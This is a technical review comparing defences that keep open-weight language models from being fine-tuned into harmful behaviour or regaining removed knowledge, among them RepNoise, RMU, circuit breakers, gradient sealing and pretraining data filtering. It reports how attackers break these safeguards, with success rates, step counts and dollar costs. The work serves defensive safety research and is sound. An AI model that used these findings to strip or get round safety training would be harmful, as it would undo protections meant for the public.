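Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-Chat with questions and answers from BeaverTails. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to 0.74, but the defended model's score reached only 0.12. In that test, the defender and attacker used the same examples. RepNoise did about as well when they used different examples from BeaverTails, and when the attacker's examples covered kinds of harm that the defender's did not.

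To find out which layers matter, they froze some of them while applying RepNoise and then attacked the resulting model:

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, double step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| *No defence* | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

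Freezing the last twelve layers made almost no difference, but freezing the earliest ones raised the score after the weakest attack from 0.08 to 0.73, which is worse than having no defence. RepNoise therefore depends on changes early in the network. One exception is that freezing only the final layer let the attack with 10,000 examples reach 0.67, even though freezing it along with the eleven layers before it had almost no effect. This may reflect the method's instability.

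### Does RepNoise remove information?

It is less clear that RepNoise works by removing information. The theory requires each harmful text, taken alone, to produce pure noise. In practice, the method only pushes the hidden states of many texts, taken together, to resemble a collection of random draws, which is a much weaker requirement. If a layer gave each of a thousand harmful texts a different number, and those numbers followed a bell curve, the collection would look just like noise even though each number still identified its text.

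Rosati and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from the hidden states whether a text was harmful. With $\beta = 0.001$, the setting behind the main results, RepNoise lowered the classifiers' average accuracy by only 0.003, which could be chance. With $\beta = 4$, it removed more of the information about harmfulness and the accuracy fell clearly, but the defence was much worse, with a strong attack raising harmfulness to 0.65 instead of 0.12. These classifiers test only whether the model can recognise harm, and RepNoise may still remove details that the model needs to write a harmful answer. The paper is also inconsistent about whether $\beta$ multiplies the noise term or the ascent term, so it is hard to say what the better setting did differently.

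Both terms seem necessary. When Rosati and colleagues left out either one, the strongest attack in that comparison raised harmfulness above 0.7. They report that using the noise term without the ascent term made the model easier to attack than the original.

The protection is fragile in other ways. Changing the random seed let the same attack raise harmfulness to 0.75 in one case and 0.77 in another, and doubling the defence's step size let it reach 0.74. The protection also depends on the source of the attacker's data. A hundred examples built from HEX-PHI, another collection of harmful questions, raised harmfulness to 0.74, while a hundred from BeaverTails left it at 0.06. When the defender also trained on other HEX-PHI examples, the score after the attack was 0.01. RepNoise therefore has the same weakness as the gate, because both need harmful examples similar to the attacker's.

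When fine-tuned on five benign tasks that turn text into structured data, the defended model learned them about as well as the original did. But it was more cautious in ordinary use. It fully answered 71% of prompts that sound dangerous but are safe to answer, down from 88%.

### Redirecting hidden states to change present behaviour

RMU and circuit breakers also move the hidden states of harmful text, but mainly to change the model's current behavior. Neither was designed to stop the model from learning later.

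RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is a method for making a model lose knowledge it already has. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a test of hazardous knowledge. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). RMU trains on two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. In simplified form, its loss is

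$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h_{\text{forget}} - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h_{\text{retain}} - h^{(0)}_{\text{retain}} \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed, $c$ is a large number and $h^{(0)}$ is the hidden state in the original model. The first part drives all hidden states for the forbidden subject towards one meaningless point. The second keeps the others where they were.

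Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to interrupt a model as it begins to write something harmful. They dropped the random target and trained each harmful hidden state to point away from its original direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h^{(0)}, h)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the new hidden state is at least 90 degrees from the old one. A second term again holds harmless hidden states in place.

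Suppose a harmful text originally gives the hidden state $(3, 0)$. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, RMU pulls this state to $(6, 8)$, along with the hidden states of every other text on the subject. Circuit breakers allow $(0, 2)$, $(-1, 2)$ or any other state at a right angle or more to the original. RepNoise sets no target for this text alone, but trains the harmful hidden states to look like noise as a group.

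Zou and colleagues tested their method against attacks that manipulate the model's inputs or hidden states. The method cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later reported a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the model's inputs. None of these attacks fine-tuned the model, so they provide little evidence about whether it would resist harmful training.

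The evidence for RMU is more direct. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) used it to suppress harmless facts and skills in Qwen3 models. After the deepest edits for geography, the models ranked the true answer first only 47% to 60% of the time when the researchers compared possible completions. But when asked a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate, the same models picked out the true answer every time. The knowledge was still there, even though all these edits had damaged other abilities beyond the limit the researchers had set.

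They also tried to remove a model's ability to program in Perl. Five edits to a single layer did this without much damage to other skills, but after training on 8 examples, each model regained at least half of what it had lost. Editing all the layers was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. In RepNoise runs, similarly sudden drops came with growing damage to the model's ability to program in Bash.

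### How much can one training step teach?

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* argues that developers' usual test of an unlearning method, the model's performance right after the edit, measures the wrong thing because a model that knows nothing about a subject may still learn it quickly.

The researchers tested this with TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about fictional authors. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model predicts without a mistake, counting back from the end. If the model gets the last 8 of 20 tokens right but misses the one before them, the extraction strength is 40%. After RMU, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters averaged about 3% on facts it had never seen. Fine-tuning on those facts raised the average to 26%.

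They then asked what limits learning in a single training step. Let $S$ be a smooth measure of forbidden capability, $g$ the gradient of the attacker's loss and $\eta$ the step size. If $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the gradient along directions that affect $S$, then

$$S(\theta - \eta g) - S(\theta) \;\le\; \eta\, L\, \lVert \Pi g \rVert + O(\eta^2)$$

where $L$ is the steepest rate at which $S$ can change near the released weights $\theta$. For a small step, the change in $S$ is approximately $-\eta$ times the dot product of the gradient of $S$ with $g$. The part of $g$ outside the sensitive directions adds nothing to this product, and a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The last term covers the curvature of $S$ and shrinks with the square of the step size.

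For example, suppose a model has three weights and $S$ depends only on the first two. If $g = (0.3, 0.4, 12)$, the sensitive part has length 0.5. With $L = 2$ and a step size of 0.01, the first term limits the gain to 0.01, even though the whole gradient is more than twenty times as long as its sensitive part.

Two models can also give the same answers at release but learn at different speeds. Suppose the forbidden output is $wu$, with $w = 0$ at release, and an attacker trains it towards 1. The output starts at zero whatever $u$ is, so a tester who looks only at the output at release can't tell models with different $u$ apart. One training step of size 0.1 changes $w$ to $0.1u$ and the output to $0.1u^2$, which is 0.1 if $u = 1$ but 0.001 if $u = 0.1$.

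The bound applies to a single step of plain gradient descent. An attacker takes many steps and can make them larger, and the sensitive directions can change as the model trains. The bound therefore identifies a quantity worth reducing but doesn't limit what a whole attack can achieve.

### Finding and sealing the paths

Gradient-Sealed Unlearning tries to reduce the sensitive part of the gradient by changing the model's activation functions' inputs. In Llama and Qwen models, each Transformer layer contains thousands of channels that compute

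$$\phi(u)\,(v \cdot h), \qquad u = w \cdot h, \qquad \phi(u) = \frac{u}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

from the incoming vector $h$ and two sets of weights, $w$ and $v$. The function $\phi$ is called SiLU. By the chain rule, the gradient for $w$ contains the slope $\phi'(u)$ as a factor. The slope varies with $u$ as follows:

| $u$ | 1 | 0 | −1.3 | −2.4 | −4 | −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi'(u)$ | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.001 |

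At $u = -4$, the slope is about a tenth of its value at zero, so for the same error, the gradient through that factor shrinks in proportion. At $u = -9$, almost no gradient gets through. Gradients can still flow through other channels, or bypass all the channels through the layer's direct connection.

The defender first identifies the channels that learning would use by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the model on forbidden examples and comparing its values of $u$ with the original's. To find the most important channels, the defender scores each one by its average increase in $u$, counting decreases as zero. A channel that rises by 0.4 on one token and falls by 0.4 on another scores 0.2 rather than zero. In the detailed analyses, the defender selected 5% of the channels in two to four layers.

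The defender then discards the copy and seals the selected channels in the original model. For each one, the sealing loss is

$$\max(0,\ u - \tau)^2$$

with a negative threshold such as $\tau = -4$. A value of $-1$ incurs a penalty of 9, while $-5$ incurs none. Two further terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal behaviour.

The smaller slopes are true derivatives of the released model, so a training program that computes gradients correctly will obtain them. This is an advantage over Huang and colleagues' threshold rule, which works only if the program applies it. But the smaller slopes depend on weights that the attacker can train.

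### Does sealing slow learning?

In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, sealing reduced the average size of the slope in the selected channels by about 24% on the defender's examples, 23% on the attacker's and 11% on harmless text. The channels were still far from closed, since $u$ was at or below $-4$ in only about 3% of cases on the attacker's examples. Ten epochs of attack undid most of the change, raising the average size of the slope on those examples from 0.308 to 0.374, compared with 0.400 before the defence.

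A 24% reduction may matter even less than it appears. The attacks used AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. If a defence reduces all of one weight's gradients by the same fraction, AdamW largely cancels the reduction. Sealing affects some tokens more than others, so it could still change what the model learns, but we can't calculate how much from a bound for plain gradient descent.

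In a separate experiment, the researchers directly blocked updates to the 10% of channels in each layer that had reacted most to the defender's examples. This reduced the rise in extraction strength by 24%. The selected channels mattered more than random ones, but most of the learning took place outside them.

The course of the attack on the same Qwen model is also hard to reconcile with the idea that sealing slows learning:

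| Model | Extraction strength at release | After ten epochs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.0% | 6.9% | 0.9 points |
| Defence without the sealing term | 4.6% | 5.8% | 1.1 points |
| Full defence | 3.4% | 5.4% | 2.0 points |

The sealed model ended lowest because it started lowest, but it gained the most during the attack. Part of that gain may have been the recovery of abilities the defence had suppressed. The differences are small and come from single runs, and the paper says they do not establish slower learning.

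### What gradient sealing achieved

The researchers tested the defence on hazardous biology with Zephyr-7B, which already knew much of the material. After 125 updates on biology texts that the defender hadn't used, the undefended model answered 65.36% of the WMDP questions correctly. The sealed model answered 34.13%, and a model protected with RMU answered 34.83%. The two defences differ by about nine questions out of 1,273, which is well within chance. RMU was slightly ahead at earlier checkpoints.

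All nine defences in this test finished between 34% and 40%, so the attack may have been too weak to show which is most robust. Proud and Fram's single-layer RMU edits failed after training on only 8 examples, although those edits concerned Perl in a different model.

For TOFU, the paper also reports a utility-limited score, the highest extraction strength at any point where the model retains at least 90% of its normal usefulness. The results varied greatly between models:

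| Model | Measure | Undefended | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Utility-limited score | 50.08 | 27.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Utility-limited score | 53.68 | 86.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | After five epochs, attacker's examples unseen | 90.92 | 92.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | After five epochs, defender has the same examples | 90.92 | 45.08 |

In the first three rows, the attacker and defender had different facts about the same invented authors. Sealing helped Llama-3.2-1B, left Llama-3.1-8B worse off than with no defence, and failed on Qwen3.5-9B. It helped Qwen3.5-9B only when the defender had the exact examples the attacker would use, so knowing the subject was not enough.

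TOFU may be an unusually hard case for this defence because learning one fact about an invented author helps little with learning the next, whereas texts on virology share concepts and vocabulary. However, the test measures how well the model has memorised the attacker's training examples, rather than whether it has acquired a dangerous skill. The paper also indicates that the defence's settings were selected separately for each measure in the main TOFU comparison. A developer has to release one model with one setting, so the results in practice could be worse.

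Sealed models could still be trained on benign data. After two epochs on economics texts, each of three sealed models had a loss within 0.005 of its undefended counterpart's. The two Llama models also became slightly more accurate on economics questions, while the Qwen model became less accurate with or without the defence. When the researchers then attacked the sealed Qwen model, its extraction strength ended at 5.1%, compared with 6.5% for the undefended one.

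### Making refusals withstand disturbance

Another approach accepts that an attacker will disturb the hidden states and prepares the model's refusals for it. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, a different group from the gate's designers, found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the hidden states of the examples from which a model learned to refuse. Larger shares of harmful data produced larger shifts. Their method, Vaccine, therefore trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs its hidden states:

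$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho}\ \mathcal{L}(w, \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a disturbance added to the hidden states at every layer, $\rho$ limits its size, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. For each update, a first pass finds the disturbance that most increases the loss. This is approximately the gradient rescaled to length $\rho$. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and $\rho = 1$, the disturbance is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A second pass adds the disturbance and trains the weights to refuse despite it. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) disturbs only selected layers, because storing disturbances for all of them takes a lot of memory.

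Vaccine requires no knowledge of what the attacker will train on. But Huang, Hu and Liu designed it for a fine-tuning service, where the provider runs the training and the customer supplies only data. It lowered the model's harmfulness score by up to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary safety training, but also reduced performance on the customer's task by up to 1.8 points.

### Guiding harmful prompts towards refusal

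The Safety Guidance Trigger, by Shin and colleagues, maps harmful prompts to hidden states that the model already produces when it refuses. RepNoise and RMU instead push hidden states into regions that the model can't process meaningfully. Shin and colleagues argue that this leaves many separate patches, which fine-tuning can easily undo.

The method first freezes the model and learns a trigger, a single vector inserted among the embeddings of a harmful prompt. Training adjusts this vector until the model refuses such prompts, even when the vector is changed slightly at random. The trigger can take any numerical values, so it needn't correspond to a word.

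The frozen model with the trigger then serves as a teacher. A second copy, the student, sees the same harmful prompt without the trigger and learns to match the teacher's hidden states at every layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \big\lVert h_{\text{student}}^{(\ell)}(x) - h_{\text{teacher}}^{(\ell)}(x, \text{trigger}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $K$ is the number of layers. On harmless prompts, the student learns to give normal answers, and a further term keeps its hidden states away from those that the trigger would produce. The developer releases only the student, which refuses without the trigger.

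Shin and colleagues attacked defended versions of Qwen3-8B-Base by training them on harmful prompts with harmful answers from BeaverTails. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic classifier, marked as unsafe:

| Defence | Before training | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 42.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Vaccine | 0.4% | 26.2% | 42.2% | 51.8% |
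| RepNoise | 0.0% | 25.2% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Booster | 0.2% | 1.6% | 13.2% | 43.0% |
| Safety Guidance Trigger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 37.8% |

The trigger method resisted the attack longest, but it had lost most of its advantage by step 500. It delayed the attack by a few hundred steps, which take little compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, which is made of several specialised subnetworks, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 1.4% after 50 steps to 35.8% after 200.

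The protection carried over between the kinds of harm that Shin and colleagues tried. They trained separate defences on prompts about cyberattacks, sensitive information and physical violence, then attacked each model with each kind. Llama Guard marked at most 8% of the answers as unsafe for any combination of defence and attack. But all three kinds came from the same dataset, so this doesn't show how well the defence would work against data from other sources.

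When training matched hidden states only at the last layer, 19.6% of the model's answers were unsafe after 300 steps, compared with 8.4% when it matched every layer. Like RepNoise's freezing test, this suggests that a defence built into ordinary weights needs to reach deep into the network. Aligning the student with randomly chosen safe answers also gave weaker protection, with 25.8% of answers unsafe, so it seems to help if harmful prompts share a consistent target.

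On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the trigger model's accuracy without worked examples fell from 77.4% to 74.5%. The RepNoise version scored 51.6%, a far larger loss than Rosati and colleagues had found on Llama 2. RepNoise needs careful tuning for each model, so better settings might have reduced this loss. Shin and colleagues report that later training on general data partly restored the trigger model's accuracy, but this doesn't show how well the model would learn a new legitimate task.

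### What each defence asks of the defender

The defences differ in what they rely on after release and in how they affect legitimate users. The table includes the gate for comparison.

| Defence | What it assumes about the attacker's data | Protected component | Measured effect on legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Hidden states resemble the build set's | Yes, the threshold rule | Blocks up to 31% of harmless examples |
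| RepNoise | Comes from a source like the defender's | None | New tasks learned about as well, but more refusals of safe prompts |
| Gradient-Sealed Unlearning | Uses the same channels as the defender's examples | None | Nearly the same loss after benign training |
| Vaccine | No particular content, but disturbs hidden states only moderately | None, but designed for training run by the provider | Up to 1.8 points lost on the new task |
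| Safety Guidance Trigger | Fails to move harmful prompts away from refusal | None | Some general accuracy lost, learning of new tasks not directly measured |

Defences without a protected component are more vulnerable to long training than the gate is, because repeating the same harmful examples can keep moving the weights away from their released values. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful after continued training than at release.

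A developer could try to combine the approaches. The Safety Guidance Trigger might work well with the gate, because it gathers the hidden states of harmful prompts near a common target and keeps them relatively stable during an attack. RepNoise would probably make gating harder, because it scatters harmful hidden states in many directions and leaves few directions empty. In either case, the developer would have to build the gate's matrix after retraining the model and test whether the new region also contains refusals and other harmless text that users want to train on.

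## Comparison with filtering the pretraining data

The gate and the other hidden-state defences are applied to a model that has already been trained. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. The released model then lacks that knowledge, so an attacker has to supply it.

### Two kinds of data filtering

People use "data filtering" for two different safeguards. Fine-tuning services use one of them, screening the examples customers upload and rejecting those that look harmful. On Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, customers bring their own data, loss functions and training loops, but the company keeps the weights and can monitor use and revoke access. Screening uploads does nothing once someone has downloaded the weights, because attackers won't screen their own data.

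The other kind is pretraining data filtering, which the developer finishes before the weights exist. It requires no further action from anyone, so only this kind is an alternative to representation-level blocking. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing weights openly.

### Why missing knowledge should cost more to restore

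An attacker can undo refusal training by reversing one general tendency, but restoring facts that were filtered out of the pretraining data requires text that covers everything the attacker wants the model to know. A model that learns the side effects of one drug, for example, learns little about the right dose of another.

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this prediction in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, with and without the medical content. They also applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the hidden states of forbidden text towards a random direction, to unfiltered models. Then they fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did.

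The RMU models started out much worse at medical text than the filtered ones, but they improved almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed more text than the RMU model to recover, by a factor that depended on how the researchers had filtered:

| What the filter did | Tokens needed to recover, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
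| Removed whole documents about medicine | 1.5 times as many |
| Left medical tokens visible but removed their gradients | 3 times as many |
| Replaced medical tokens with a placeholder | 13 times as many |

The method in the second row is close to a backward gate, except that it is triggered by a classifier's label instead of the model's hidden states, and it acts during pretraining, when the developer controls training. It did worse than the placeholder, perhaps because the model could still use the medical tokens as context and so learn something about them.

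Filtering whole documents was only slightly more durable than RMU, so leaving material out of the pretraining data does not guarantee much durability by itself. Document filtering is also crude. An article on genetically modified crops may contain two sentences about vaccines, and the filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to biology. Their largest model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

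### The filter in Deep Ignorance

The best-known test of filtering against fine-tuning attacks is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were an annealing phase, in which developers give a model more high-quality and specialised text. The researchers wanted to keep out the kind of knowledge that the biology part of WMDP tests. This knowledge relates to biological weapons but is not itself dangerous.

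The filter has two stages. The first is a list of keywords, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass immediately, and about 92% of the pretraining documents did. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge and drops those above a threshold. A newspaper report on an outbreak, for example, might contain several keywords but still pass the classifier. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

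For the strictest model, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. A second model used the same strict filter for pretraining and the two-stage filter for annealing, which removed 5.0% of the annealing documents.

A model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general abilities.

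### How well the filtered models resisted training

To attack the models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the 24,453 documents for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated all the weights and two used LoRA. They ran the same attacks on unfiltered models with circuit breakers, which turn the hidden states of harmful text away from their original direction. The filtered models were more resistant, and the paper reports that they outperformed existing defences applied after training by more than a factor of ten.

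The attacker in *Deep Ignorance* had the documents from which the defenders had drawn their keywords, and so could put back the kind of text that the filter took out. In this respect, the paper's test is harder than those of the gate, where similar overlap made the defence look good because the gate blocks examples it has already seen.

Two studies describe the figure of 10,000 steps differently. O'Brien and colleagues give it as the length of the attack that their models resisted. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a later study from AISI and the University of Oxford by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), describes it as the amount of training that can restore the lost performance. The computing is cheap on either reading, since the later study puts the cost of one run of the attack at about $50.

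O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They hope the scarcity of training data will be a bigger obstacle. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to collect good training text. This estimate is a guess, since they acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works.

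Filtering also remained effective after benign fine-tuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the forbidden subject, whereas circuit breakers quickly stopped working.

### Filtering combined with circuit breakers

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breakers did not, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of such text wherever it comes from.

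The two defences therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Models with both filtering and circuit breakers resisted worked examples in the prompt and direct manipulation of their hidden states better than models with only one of the defences. Against fine-tuning, the combination was at best slightly better than filtering alone. None of the models withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant passage.

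The importance of the open-book weakness is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it without the model. But a capable model can also explain a passage, connect it with others and correct the reader's mistakes. O'Brien, the paper's lead author, has written separately that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

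### Protein models

Developers of biological models rely on filtering more than most other AI developers do. These models are trained on protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text, and several developers have left viral sequences out of the training data before releasing the weights. Scale, an AI company that studied this approach with Princeton and other institutions, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model's hidden layers despite the filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

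Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on ESM-2 protein models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data as a control and others on filtered data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

A filter that removed all viral proteins reduced the benefit of using larger models for viral proteins, but not for other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation score for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins (maximum 1) rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering therefore hurt larger models more on viral proteins, and Rathi and Radford had found the same pattern for medicine.

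Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the performance. The table shows how much computing the models trained with the broadest filter needed to catch up at predicting viral proteins. The costs for the two smaller models are based on the study's rate for the largest.

| Parameters | Computing needed (in $10^{18}$ operations) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | about \$1 |
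| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | about \$14 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | \$47–79 |

The cost of restoring a model rises with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But if the cost kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model a hundred times larger than their biggest would cost between \$4,700 and \$7,900, which many attackers could afford.

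Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed a larger fraction of their pretraining tokens to recover, and they note that Rathi and Radford's results show the opposite trend. The two results may not conflict, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Suppose a model ten times larger needs twice as many tokens to recover. The fraction doubles if both models get the same amount of pretraining, but falls to a fifth if the larger model gets ten times as much.

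The filtered model regained some performance without seeing the removed data. When the researchers trained it to predict mutations in non-viral proteins only, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model given the same extra training still scored much higher. A legitimate user could therefore reverse part of the filter's effect by accident.

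AISI sums up the study by calling filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The result may not fully apply to language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attacker's main difficulty is finding good text, but most of the relevant protein data are public, so an attacker would have little trouble finding them. The study also tested one design with a single run per model, and it measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

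### Can a developer separate dangerous knowledge from the rest?

Filtering pretraining data works only if developers can identify what to remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting this information. Prompting a large Claude model was the most accurate, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they relied on a small model trained for the purpose.

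At the threshold they chose, the filtered model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics or science. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing already gets 25%:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

That is a fair way to calculate it, but the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to begin with, and the filter removed only a third of it. Adding the large model as a second check on flagged documents gave slightly worse results than not filtering. This two-step check had done best on the synthetic documents that the researchers used to compare detectors, and real pretraining text probably looks different. They did not fine-tune the filtered model on harmful data, so they did not test whether the effect of filtering would survive it.

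Thinking Machines has published no experiments on removing dangerous capabilities from a model while preserving its general intelligence, but it thinks early results make the idea worth pursuing. It also cautions that a capable model might infer the missing knowledge from what it does know, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to \$50,000 in computing credits for work on open-weight safety, including research on what a model can still learn from data that passes a filter.

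The evidence so far on the first doubt is mildly reassuring. In both scaling studies, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. If models could easily infer what a filter had removed, the gap should have shrunk, because larger models should be better at it. But neither study used models larger than 3 billion parameters, and both tested how well a model predicts text or proteins, not whether it can reason its way to an answer. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

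### Blocking gradients during pretraining

With filtering, a developer who wants some versions of a model to have the dangerous knowledge, for example for vetted biologists, has to pretrain each version separately. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoid this with gradient routing, the masking technique that Cloud and colleagues used to make a network represent different digits in separate halves.

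They add small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main part, which is always on, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 0 or 1. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is on and always learns, while the shared weights learn only some of the time. In the main experiment they did so for half of the batches. Setting that module's $m_i$ to 0 afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

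Roland and colleagues tested this on an 800-million-parameter model, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the sensitive subjects. They fine-tuned each version on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. The modular model resisted this fine-tuning about as well as models trained on filtered data, and much better than one that had unlearned the subject after training. The attack was about 600 times smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models.

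A developer of open-weight models could delete the modules before release. An attacker could switch off the gate's gradient rule, but a model released this way would have no such rule.

### Filtering and the gate compared

| | Pretraining data filtering | The gate |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Keeps specialised knowledge out | Keeps existing refusals in place |
| When the developer applies it | Before pretraining | After training, before release |
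| Expense | Under 1% of training computing in *Deep Ignorance*, but a whole new pretraining run if the model already exists | Running a few hundred examples through the model and computing one matrix |
| Harm to useful abilities | Little on general tests, but legitimate users lose the subject too | Answers stay the same, but up to 31% of harmless training examples have no effect |
| Protected component | None | The threshold rule |
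| What the attacker must supply | Text with the missing knowledge, for training or in the prompt | Harmful examples that the gate does not recognise, or a way around the threshold rule |

The first row matters most. Filtering does little to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

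Filtering can also fail at later stages of training. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried to remove unwanted behaviours from a model by dropping the training examples that seemed to cause them. For two of the behaviours, dropping certain examples had no effect, but replacing their answers with ones written by a different model did. The model had evidently learned these behaviours from examples that looked harmless.

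The gate has the opposite limitation, because a region built from harmful questions and answers may not cover the scientific papers that would restore missing knowledge. Covering them would require adding papers to the build set, which has very little room. The documents in the *Deep Ignorance* attack total about 150 million tokens, while the exact null space for Qwen3-14B ran out after fewer than 12,000. The approximate version could take in more, but a region broad enough to cover that literature would probably block much of ordinary biology too.

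In *Deep Ignorance*, the developer trained on 550 billion tokens and the attacker on 305 million, so pretraining took about 1,800 times as much computing as the attack. Filtering adds less than 1% to the pretraining computation, which is a small addition for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. But a developer who finds a gap in the filter afterwards has to repeat the whole run, while rebuilding a gate with a bad threshold takes an afternoon.

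### Would the two work together?

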